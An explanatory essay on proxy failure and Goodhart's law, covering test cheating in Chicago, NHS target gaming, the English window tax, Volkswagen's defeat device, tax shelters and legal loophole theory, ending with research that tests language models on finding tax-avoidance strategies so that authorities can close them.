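Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is a measure of impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can choose between a drink worth 50 and a benefit worth 100 that comes three days later if they stay sober. Ten days before the drink, the two options are worth 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and 100/14 ≈ 7.1, so the person plans to stay sober. When the drink is on the table, they are worth 50 and 100/4 = 25, so the person drinks. If people discounted the future by the same percentage every day, their preference would never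 reverse. On this view, the goal is whatever the person prefers outside these temporary reversals.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction in 1988. As John and colleagues present it, addicts by definition prefer taking drugs because they take them, so the proxy has no separate goal to miss. John and colleagues reply that this rules out the failure by assumption instead of showing that it doesn't occur.

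Ainslie's reversals strengthen the reply. Someone who throws away their cigarettes in the morning and buys another packet in the evening has revealed two preferences, and the principle that choices reveal preferences doesn't determine which one counts. Becker and Murphy's position is still a useful warning, because outsiders can easily call a habit a failure when they merely disapprove of it. Evidence that the user tries to stop is a much better reason to call it a failure than an observer's opinion of what they ought to want.

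### Changed environments and optimisation

As with the peahen, the "goal" of a drive is shorthand that implies no intention, and John and colleagues defend such language as convenient. In another commentary on their article, Jonathan Bartlett objects that they treat natural selection and the choice of an action as equivalent. A person can take a step now because of where it will lead, while natural selection can only favour what already works. This helps to explain why drives go out of date, since selection could not adapt beetles to bottles that did not yet exist.

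A more serious difficulty in applying Goodhart's law to these cases is that the law concerns proxies that get worse because something optimises them. Biologists use "evolutionary mismatch" for a different process, in which the environment changes and a once useful behaviour becomes harmful. John and colleagues give the example of putting on weight easily, which helped people to survive when future meals were uncertain.

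The beetles are a case of mismatch. Shiny brown surfaces became an unreliable cue because people dropped bottles by the roadside, not because the males pursued the cue. Those people were not trying to attract beetles, and the bottles would have resembled females just as much if every male had been half as eager. The males' persistence did make the mistake more harmful, by keeping them in place while the ants attacked.

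John and colleagues argue that even random changes in a complex environment will tend to separate a proxy from its goal, and that optimisation makes such changes more likely. The point about optimisation fits food and drugs much better than it fits litter. Companies keep making what sells, so products that trigger a drive more strongly tend to replace those that trigger it less. Sacco likewise describes a modern economy that produces and markets "super-addictive" goods on an unprecedented scale, for brains that evolved when resources were scarce.

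| Case | What separated the cue from its usual outcome | Did optimising the cue help to cause this? |
|---|---|---|
| Jewel beetles | Litter that happened to resemble females | No |
| Gull chicks | Artificial bills and rods | Yes, but the researchers did the searching, not the chicks |
| Easy weight gain | Plentiful food | Partly, where companies design food to be hard to resist |
| Aspartame | A sweet molecule that supplies almost no energy | Yes, because buyers reward sweetness without calories |
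| Addictive drugs | Chemicals that raise dopamine directly | Yes, because users repeat what raises it and sellers supply more |

The two causes need different remedies. Clearing the bottles from the roadside would solve the beetles' problem, because litter does not change in response to them. Banning one addictive product may help for a while, but companies have a reason to look for another as long as the drive remains and they can profit from it.

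## What happens when institutions reward a number?

A teacher, a hospital manager or a finance minister knows exactly which number is rewarded and can respond to it within a year, unlike weeds, which cannot know which trait the farmer is selecting. There are many stories about such responses, but, like the story of the Hanoi bounty, they rarely show how common the gaming was or what would have happened without the reward. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that faced no reward, or a way of detecting gaming that doesn't rely on people admitting to it.

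### Cheating in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's school district attached consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam that its pupils already took every year. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and could dismiss or reassign the staff if results did not improve. Pupils in three grades needed a minimum score to advance to the next grade.

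Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who changed pupils' answers or supplied them. They had every answer that pupils in the relevant grades gave from 1993 to 2000, and they combined two signs of cheating. One is a class whose scores leap and then fall back, because the pupils never learned what the scores implied. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

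SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose gain ranks at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year gets a figure of 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)² ≈ 1.71. If a good teacher produces the same gain this year and the pupils make a middling gain next year, the figure is only 1.15. The other sign of cheating is an odd pattern of answers, such as half the pupils in a weak class giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions.

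Suspicious answers can appear by chance, and so can a jump in scores followed by a fall. Across most classrooms the two are only slightly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share whose scores jumped and then fell rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relation in the middle of the range to predict that share for the most suspicious classes, and counted the excess above the prediction as cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests each year.

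That is probably an undercount. In simulations where a teacher cheated by correcting six answers for half a class, the method detected it less than 60 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated good teachers who had raised scores by as much.

The best check came in spring 2002, when the district let researchers retest over 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the regular exam. The table shows the average gain in reading since the previous spring, in the test's units.

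| Classrooms | Gain on the regular exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats lost more than half their gains, while the classes that Jacob and Levitt had picked out as well taught kept theirs.

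The new consequences also led to more cheating in low-achieving classrooms, where each of the two reforms raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 per cent. Classes with average or better results showed no increase. The threats were fairly mild, since the district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during the period. Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' exam were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat, and mixed-grade classes, where a teacher who cheats has to work with two different papers, were 65 per cent less likely to show signs of it.

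### Do higher scores carry over to other tests?

Cheating accounts for very little of the rise in Chicago's scores. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared the city with other urban districts in Illinois and the Midwest that had no similar accountability policy. Score trends in Chicago and the other districts matched closely until 1996 and then diverged. He estimated that the policy raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading, which are large effects for a school reform.

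Illinois also ran its own exam, which carried no such consequences, and Chicago's scores on it made no comparable jump. Answers to individual questions on the Iowa test help to explain why. In maths, pupils improved most on computation and number concepts, which the test emphasises, and little or not at all on estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. In reading, they improved most on questions near the end, probably because they kept trying for longer. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which usually removed their scores from the official results. Scores in science and social studies grew more slowly than those in maths and reading.

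This is a partial proxy failure, because the children did learn to compute better, though the value of that depends on what they would otherwise have learned. Anyone who read the city's results as a measure of general attainment would have overestimated the progress. Texas may have had the same problem. Education Next (2022), an education magazine, reports that pass rates on the state's 10th-grade exam rose from 57 to 78 per cent between 1994 and 2000. It adds that research on such policies tends to find little or no improvement on low-stakes tests that cover similar content in a different format.

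The main weakness of these comparisons is that places with and without a policy may differ in other ways. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) avoided this problem with a randomised trial in 100 struggling Kenyan primary schools. A Dutch charity offered teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random, prizes for good exam results. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary.

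The charity had anticipated some gaming. It counted every pupil enrolled at the start, so a school could not gain by recruiting bright newcomers or losing weak pupils. A pupil who missed a multiple-choice paper received 15 points, less than the 25 or so that guessing would earn, so a school could not gain by keeping weak pupils away from the exam. But a teacher could now add about ten points by persuading an absentee to turn up and guess.

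In the second year, the programme schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two-thirds of the difference came from more pupils sitting the exam. Among those who sat it, scores were about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The estimated effect was close to zero on a separate exam that did not count towards the prizes and used mostly fill-in-the-blank questions.

The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the two exams could be due to chance. The teachers' behaviour is more informative. They had been absent about one day in five, and the prizes did not improve their attendance. Three-quarters of those interviewed said they were setting more homework, but their pupils reported no more than pupils in the other schools. Headmasters did report more exam-preparation sessions. The advantage on the formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended. The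 proxy therefore rose with little improvement in the goal, though there is no sign that the programme made the children's education worse.

Rewards for test results can work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* describes a Texas scheme that paid teachers $500 to $1,000 for each pupil who scored high enough on an Advanced Placement exam, a national test of college-level work. It also paid those pupils smaller sums. The scheme produced significant positive results, unlike most of the American schemes in the same review.

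### Targets and gaming in English hospitals

From 2001 the English Department of Health published a star rating for each NHS trust, a local body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other public health services. The ratings drew on about 50 measures, including a few key targets. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no such system, so they offer a rough comparison.

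*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that in March 2003 almost no one on England's waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited over 12 months, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Waits in the other three countries had generally not improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004.

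Bevan and Hood also collected evidence that some of this was false:

- Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. A graph of such times has a spike at eight minutes.
- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the door until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up the ambulances.
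- One target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours. Staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

In 2004/05, official statistics showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had.

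In the worst case, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover and which competed with new appointments for the same doctors' time. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real. Carol Propper and colleagues later used the differences between the UK's health services as a natural experiment, in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), and found that the targets did reduce waiting, with no apparent decline in other aspects of care. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman searched data on English hospitals for the side effects that critics of the emergency target had predicted. They found that waits had fallen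 dramatically, with no evidence of the predicted side effects.

These results can be reconciled with the cases that Bevan and Hood describe. In the studies they cite, the share of organisations caught gaming ranged from 7 to 33 per cent. A trick that a minority of hospitals use occasionally may hurt some patients without showing up in national averages.

### The four-hour target and mortality

The most striking evidence of benefit concerns the same emergency target. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a threshold later lowered to 95 per cent. Departures therefore bunched just before the four-hour mark, which Bevan and Hood list among the signs of gaming.

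Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used distortions in waiting times to measure the target's effects. In studies of this kind, researchers estimate what a smooth distribution of waiting times would have looked like without the target, attribute departures from it to the target, and examine what happened to the patients whose waits changed. Gruber and colleagues found that the target shortened those patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14 per cent.

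The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates this at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Each extra year of life in good health cost £20,000 to £30,000, about what the NHS is normally willing to pay. If the bunching had come only from staff recording false times, deaths should not have fallen. The target distorted doctors' decisions, as its critics had feared, but patients seem to have benefited as a result.

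The reason fewer people died is less certain. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers report that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those with the largest rise in admissions. They acknowledge that this comparison does not establish cause.

A 14 per cent fall is also a lot to attribute to 21 minutes, although an average can include much longer delays. Other research makes at least the direction of the effect plausible. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on an observational study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours.

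Evidence from other countries is mixed. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which funded the research, hundreds fewer patients died after the country introduced a six-hour target. Australia's four-hour targets reduced overcrowding, but Open Forum reports that their effect on deaths within 30 days remains unclear.

### Growth figures and night-time lights

Governments can misreport their own economic growth, just as hospitals can misreport their own waiting times, and fewer inspectors check the governments' figures. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with satellite measurements of light at night. Places generally grow brighter as their economies grow, and statistical offices don't control the satellites. If all governments reported equally honestly, a given increase in light should correspond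 to about the same increase in reported GDP under any political system.

Martínez found that autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. His results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent. At that rate, a country that reports 5 per cent growth has grown by about 3.7 per cent.

Light is a crude measure of economic activity, and autocracies may differ from democracies in what they produce or how they use electricity. Martínez tested many such explanations and found that they did not remove the gap. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate and faced fewer constraints, which fits manipulation better than differences in geography or industry. The method cannot prove that any particular country manipulated its figures. It also works only because nobody has yet had much reason to manipulate the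 lights. A government judged by brightness could increase it by leaving street lamps on.

### Publishing in science

Universities often reward scientists for the number of papers they publish. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath built a model in which this damages research even if every scientist is honest. Laboratories differ in how much effort they put into rigorous methods. Those that put less effort into each study run more studies and get more false positives, and journals publish positive results more readily. The laboratories that publish most produce more new laboratories, which inherit their methods. Over many rounds, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. Penalising laboratories whose results fail to replicate slows the decline in the model but doesn't stop it.

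Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, adds scientists who also want to do their job well. His model represents the proxy and the goal as two directions, with an angle between them:

i = cos(angle)

Here i is how much someone who works only for the proxy contributes to the goal, and it depends on the angle between the two. At 0 degrees the proxy is perfect. At 60 degrees they contribute half as much as the proxy suggests, at 90 degrees they contribute nothing, and beyond that they do harm. People drift towards the proxy until they reach a fairly stable level, which depends on this angle and on how strongly they care about the goal for its own sake.

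Both models show only that such a decline could happen. Smaldino and McElreath offer some support from reviews of about 60 years of social and behavioural research. The studies' statistical power (their chance of detecting a real effect) had not improved, despite repeated warnings that it was too low. Competition for publications would explain this, but so would habit or the cost of larger samples.

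More recent field evidence comes from *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson et al., 2025), which tracked suspected products of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated articles to people who need publications. It estimated that the number of suspected articles doubles about every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole takes about 15 years to double. Some of that growth may be due to more people looking for fakes. There is also no comparison group of scientists who gain nothing from publishing, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the fraud results from rewards for publishing.

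### When people come to care about the number

A teacher who alters an answer sheet knows that the pupils have learned nothing from it. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count instead. A student who came to university out of curiosity begins to choose courses for the grades.

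Someone who games a measure uses it to get something else, such as money or a quiet life, and has no reason to game it once the reward disappears. Other people come to value the number itself, and may pursue it honestly even with no reward and nobody watching. Merton's rule-bound bureaucrats were an early example of this.

Nguyen objects mainly that people who adopt an institution's measure as their own value let the institution decide what matters to them. Institutions design measures to be easy to collect and compare across thousands of people, so even an accurate measure cannot closely fit any one person's life.

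Some people would reply that they chose the number and are happier with it. A clear target can get a reluctant runner out of the house, and a runner who still notices when their knees hurt has lost little. Nguyen's case is a philosophical argument supported by examples, so it does not show how often capture happens. If capture is common, it may matter to institutions as well as to individuals, because in Braganza's model, caring about the goal for its own sake is what stops the slide towards the proxy.

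### What separates the targets that helped

High stakes alone do not explain which targets failed. The English target probably saved lives, although managers could lose their jobs over it, while the Kenyan scheme, in which teachers could win a tea set, did little for children's learning. Within Chicago, however, higher stakes did lead to more cheating. Higher stakes seem to increase both honest effort and gaming, and other factors determine which dominates.

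The effect of rewarding a number depends partly on how close the number is to the goal. For a seriously ill patient, a long wait is itself harmful, so staff who really shorten it do some good whatever their motives. A test score is only a sign of what a pupil knows, and a teacher can raise it without cheating while teaching little beyond what the test covers.

How easily a number can be faked also matters. Ambulance services recorded the response times that decided their own ratings, and it was unclear when timing should start. Deaths are much harder to misreport, but death rates can still be gamed by selecting patients. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that surgeons with published death rates avoid high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation. When the typical death rate is about 2 per cent, one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year.

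Auditing can expose false figures. When auditors made spot checks at 41 English trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. But nobody audited the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the government had little wish to do so because it was keen to announce shorter waits. Jacob and Levitt think ordinary exam security would have prevented much of the cheating in Chicago at low cost. However, an audit would not have found anything wrong with a teacher who drilled pupils in computation.

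None of these studies varied the four factors separately, and the countries and services differ in many other ways. The English waiting targets come closest to holding the stakes constant, because they were part of one regime in which managers faced the same penalties. The emergency target covered nearly every patient who arrived, and those whose waits it shortened were less likely to die. The eye-clinic target counted only new patients, and meeting it left patients waiting for a follow-up worse off.

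## Why do legal rules leave loopholes, and who finds them?

Legal rules can leave gaps like the one in the English eye-clinic target. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to discuss how far general words reach. If the ban is meant to keep the park safe and quiet, "vehicle" is a proxy for whatever would make it dangerous or noisy. Read literally, the ban keeps out an ambulance coming for an injured child but allows someone to gallop a horse across the lawn.

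In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that rules in general have this structure. Lawmakers choose a feature that usually accompanies the harm they want to prevent, and officials apply the rule wherever they find that feature, even if the harm is absent. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. Lawmakers could instead ban "anything harmful", but people would then struggle to know in advance what was allowed.

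A loophole is conduct that satisfies the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in Huang (2013), similarly defines it as "a way to avoid a rule without violating its literal requirements". Tax lawyers call it avoidance when someone legally arranges their affairs to pay less tax, and evasion when someone illegally fails to pay what they owe, for example by hiding income.

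### The window tax

King William III introduced a tax on windows in England in 1696. It was meant to charge people according to their means, using the number of windows as a proxy for the value of a house. An earlier tax on hearths had caused resentment because assessors had to enter people's homes, but assessors could count windows from outside. The proxy was crude from the start, since, as Adam Smith pointed out, a country house with a rent of £10 might have more windows than a London house with a rent of £500.

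From 1747, people with fewer than ten windows paid no window tax. Those with 10 to 14 paid 6 pence for every window, those with 15 to 19 paid 9 pence, and those with 20 or more paid 12 pence. Because each rate applied to all the windows in a house, the tenth window added 60 pence to the yearly bill, more than 1 per cent of an average income.

In *The Window Tax*, Oates and Schwab (2015) collected records of 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, most in the market town of Ludlow. Far more houses had a window count just below each tax threshold than at it.

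| Threshold | Yearly tax just below | Yearly tax at the threshold | Houses just below | Houses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 0 pence | 60 pence | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 windows | 84 pence | 135 pence | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 171 pence | 240 pence | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 per cent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 per cent in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different counties, so some of the difference may be local. But the historian M. Dorothy George reported that the number of seven-window houses in England and Wales fell by nearly two-thirds when Parliament began to tax them too in 1766.

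To estimate the damage, Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households with and without a similar window tax. The tax reduced the average number of windows from 16.2 to 14.1. About three-quarters of the households that chose nine windows would have had more without the tax. The tax therefore made a nine-window house a less reliable sign of modest means, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Someone who bricks up a window to escape the tax loses light and air, and the government gains nothing. Oates and Schwab put this loss at 13.4 per cent of the revenue from the tax. Among households that stopped just below a threshold, it was 62 per cent of what they paid. Both figures depend on an estimate of how strongly people respond to the price of windows, which Oates and Schwab could not check against independent evidence. They also cover only what windows were worth to the residents, so they leave out the spread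 of disease. A physician blamed blocked windows for a typhus outbreak in Carlisle in 1781 that killed 52 people, though his diagnosis may not be reliable.

People who permanently blocked a window were avoiding the window tax. Others evaded it by boarding up their windows until the collector had gone. From 1747, they risked a fine of 20 shillings for each window they reopened without giving notice. Some homeowners kept a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as a store and exploit an exemption for commercial buildings. Whether that was avoidance or evasion is less clear.

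### Heavier cars and Volkswagen's software

Japan's fuel-economy rules set a lower target for heavier cars. A single target might be trivial for a small hatchback and unattainable for a van, which is a reason to take weight into account. But Japan's targets fell in steps, which gave carmakers a reason to add weight.

Suppose cars below 1,500 kg must travel at least 14 km per litre of fuel, and cars at or above that weight only 12 km. A car that weighs 1,480 kg and travels 13 km per litre fails. If its maker adds 20 kg, it passes, although it now burns slightly more fuel.

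Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that the rules made vehicles heavier. Like the houses in Ludlow, the cars bunched at the thresholds, though on the heavier side, where the target was easier. The data covered ten years and two changes in the regulations, so they could examine whether the bunching changed with the rules. An earlier draft reported that about 10 per cent of vehicles bunched. It estimated that the extra weight cost society about $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year, because heavier cars impose greater costs on other people, for example in collisions.

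Unlike the carmakers in Japan, Volkswagen broke the rules. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American law explicitly banned such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The company gamed a proxy, the laboratory test, but it did so through fraud rather than a loophole. Regulators can detect this kind of fraud by testing cars on the road, whereas weighing the Japanese cars more carefully would have found nothing wrong, because they really were heavier.

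### How advisers find tax shelters

Anyone in Ludlow could see that nine windows were taxed less than ten, but many modern tax schemes combine several obscure provisions. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructs 36 known American tax strategies, each with between two and nine steps. Experts needed at least nine hours to construct and check each one. Twenty-nine came from a public list of suspect transactions kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

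One of the strategies moves a loss from one person to another. A foreigner, F, owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. T, an American taxpayer, wants a loss to deduct from his income.

1. F puts the asset into a trust. Under the tax code, the trust takes over F's original cost of $100 for tax purposes.
2. A second trust within the first holds the asset, and T receives the sole power to take its capital or income for himself. The code treats someone with this power as the owner.
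3. When the trust disposes of the asset for $20, T claims a loss of $80.

At a tax rate of 35 per cent, T saves $28, although F lost the $80. F keeps property rights worth $20, so the scheme costs him nothing. In 2008 the IRS listed a very similar scheme, the "distressed asset trust", as abusive.

Both provisions make sense separately. Carrying over the original cost stops people from wiping out a taxable gain by giving an asset away, and treating whoever controls a trust as its owner stops them from hiding their income in it. The problem appears only when someone combines the two, and nobody can check every combination, because even 1,000 provisions can form about 41 billion groups of four.

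Advisers look for loopholes because one good scheme can save many clients money. In 2003 a US Senate subcommittee reported that the accounting firm KPMG had over 500 "active tax products" that it could offer to multiple clients. Once a firm has paid for the research, selling the scheme again costs it little. But repeated sales also make a scheme easier for the authorities to notice, so advisers guard the details.

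Blair-Stanek and colleagues assign 21 of their 36 tax strategies to "legal cleverness", in which the wording of the law lets a taxpayer escape a tax entirely. Another ten delay the tax, and five shift income to someone who pays less tax. A strategy may depend on an uncertain reading of the law. In the United States, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy may escape penalties if it has a "reasonable basis", even if a court would reject it. Some taxpayers therefore use schemes that would probably fail in court and hope that nobody audits them.

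The sociologist Doreen McBarnet and the lawyer Christopher Whelan call this practice "creative compliance", meaning that people follow the letter of the law in a way that defeats the policy behind it. It occurs well beyond tax, wherever people have the motive and resources to resist the law by legal means. In British company accounting, for example, firms borrowed through businesses that they controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary, so the debt did not appear in the group's accounts. A more precise definition may not solve this, because the firm's advisers can then see exactly what they have to avoid.

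Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of the failed energy company Enron, described a similar approach in a 2012 lecture that Huang attended. He said he had "used the rules to subvert the rules", with the approval of Enron's lawyers and accountants, and that more complex rules gave him more opportunities. Fastow claimed that he broke only the spirit of the law, but he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud, and Huang dismisses the claim. Fastow admitted that his deals had misrepresented the company, and securities law forbids misleading investors about important facts.

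### Are loopholes drafting errors?

Two of the 36 tax strategies exploit well-known flaws in the wording of a tax law that Congress passed in 2017. Better drafting would remove loopholes like these. On Schauer's account, it would not remove all loopholes, because even a carefully drafted rule is a generalisation and will not fit its purpose perfectly.

Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, rejects both explanations in *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011). He had already claimed in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. He calls the usual explanation the "mismatch theory" and argues in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, that it cannot explain religious workarounds. For example, some believers whose religion forbids lending at interest buy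 an object from the borrower, who agrees in advance to buy it back later at a higher price, yet these believers surely do not think that God drafted the ban carelessly.

This is weaker evidence than Katz suggests, because some believers may think God wants them to obey the exact words and nothing more. If so, the words are the goal rather than a proxy for it, and there is no gap between the two to exploit.

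Katz argues that loopholes exist because the law has to combine several criteria, and any reasonable way of doing so can be manipulated. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, he compares loopholes to "killer amendments". One majority of legislators may prefer a bill to the existing law, another may prefer an amended version to the original bill, and a third may prefer the existing law to the amended version. An opponent can then defeat the bill by proposing the amendment.

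His main legal example is self-defence. In many places, someone under deadly attack may not kill the attacker if they can escape safely, but may do so if the only alternative is to be killed. Someone who wants to kill an enemy can therefore provoke an attack in a place with no way out. Levmore, in *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, explains that the law here rests on two principles, that an attacker does not deserve to die for the attack and that people may do what is necessary to defend their rights.

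Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, turn this argument into mathematics. They treat the law as a function that picks out the legal options from whatever options a person has. Suppose that the law gave every option a fixed score and permitted only those with the highest score available:

- If the options are to kill or be killed, both are legal, so they must have equal scores.
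- If escape is also possible, being killed is still legal but killing is not, so being killed must have the higher score.

The two requirements contradict each other, so no such scores exist. Katz and Sandroni use a result by the economist Amartya Sen to show that only a law based on a single ranking of this kind is immune to two basic tricks. The first makes an illegal option legal by removing other options, as the person who gives up an escape route does, and the second makes it legal by adding options. They argue that no reasonable legal system could use a single ranking, because whether an act is acceptable often depends on the alternatives.

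Levmore doubts that a single decision-maker who combines principles must be inconsistent, since they could give each option points. Katz and Sandroni accept that this would prevent the two tricks, but think the resulting law would be intolerable. In the self-defence case, it would have to either permit killing when the defender could escape or forbid it when the defender could not.

Another law professor's review of *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (Ferzan, 2012) raises a more serious objection. The retreat rule is meant to ensure that defenders kill only when necessary. Someone who deliberately gives up a safe escape creates the necessity, so they follow the rule while defeating its purpose. Katz's main example therefore fits the theory he rejects. The fixed scores fail partly because they treat killing after being trapped and killing after arranging to be trapped as the same option, but a court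 could distinguish them.

Another of Katz and Sandroni's examples supports them better. An owner dishonestly sells the same land three times:

- The first buyer fails to register the purchase.
- The second buyer registers, but knew about the first sale.
- The third buyer registers later and knew nothing about the first sale.

The first buyer has a better claim than the second, who acted in bad faith. The second has a better claim than the third, because the second registered earlier. The third has a better claim than the first, who never registered. If the first buyer would win a case involving all three, a first buyer who is losing to the third can win by bringing in the second. Each rule is sensible, and it is hard to tell from the rules' purpose which buyer should win, so the mismatch theory does not explain this loophole.

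The window tax, by contrast, created a loophole by using a single crude proxy for wealth, so we don't need a theory about combining criteria to explain it. The trust scheme fits both accounts, because it arises from a combination of sensible rules and also defeats an obvious purpose, which is to let people deduct only their own losses.

Katz and Sandroni prove that any method of combining legal doctrines that follows the doctrines where they agree will, for some set of doctrines, produce law that is open to both tricks. Their theorem doesn't show how often real loopholes arise this way. They now say that their theory complements the usual account, a position that is easier to defend than Katz's earlier claim about most loopholes. The evidence suggests that some loopholes are drafting errors, many follow from the use of general rules, and others appear when sensible rules interact.

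Katz also concludes that lawyers who exploit loopholes deserve no more blame than a chess player who sacrifices a piece. Huang replies that people object to a particular use of a loophole because it seems unfair, and that showing that loopholes are inevitable does not answer this objection.

### Can machines search for loopholes?

In 2022 Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed "Shelter Check", a system that would read tax law and find tax-avoidance strategies before advisers did. They restated the aim in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), an article about a tax calculation that the language model GPT-4 got wrong. Legislators could use such a system to check a bill before passing it.

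Their 2025 study tested parts of the task on language models, using the 36 known strategies. In one test, the researchers sabotaged each strategy by changing a step. In the trust scheme, for example, they gave F, instead of T, the power over the second trust, so T could no longer claim the loss. An expert would reject all 36 sabotaged versions, but OpenAI's o3 classified 12 as legally viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 classified 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 classified 20. When the researchers removed one step from a strategy, the best results matched the missing step in slightly more than half of the attempts.

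The researchers gave two older models the relevant law, the background facts and the aim, and asked them to devise whole strategies, which a tax expert then graded. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 workable strategies out of 36, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, and one loses $100 while the other gains $100. The fund first closes the losing bet, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent. The fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, and only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The taxpayer reports a net loss of $80, although the two bets cancelled out. Congress had restricted such paired bets, but closing both in the same year avoids the restriction.

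The researchers searched for earlier descriptions of this scheme and found none. They could not rule out that the model had seen a private document, though they think it unlikely. They also gave the model a large head start by selecting the relevant provisions from a known strategy, whereas an adviser who starts from the whole tax code has to find them first.

These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Checking may remain a problem even if newer models produce better ideas. When o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 graded the invented strategies, their grades correlated with the expert's at only 0.30 to 0.48. A tax authority that used these models would still need experts to separate real threats from schemes that do not work.

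Another approach is to translate the law into computer code and let a program search it for loopholes. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles simulated people trying different sequences of legal actions and looked for unusually profitable sequences. The simulation exposed a loophole in their test case, but it used only one interpretation of the law and a limited sample of possible actions. The main obstacle was that language models did not translate the law into code well enough.

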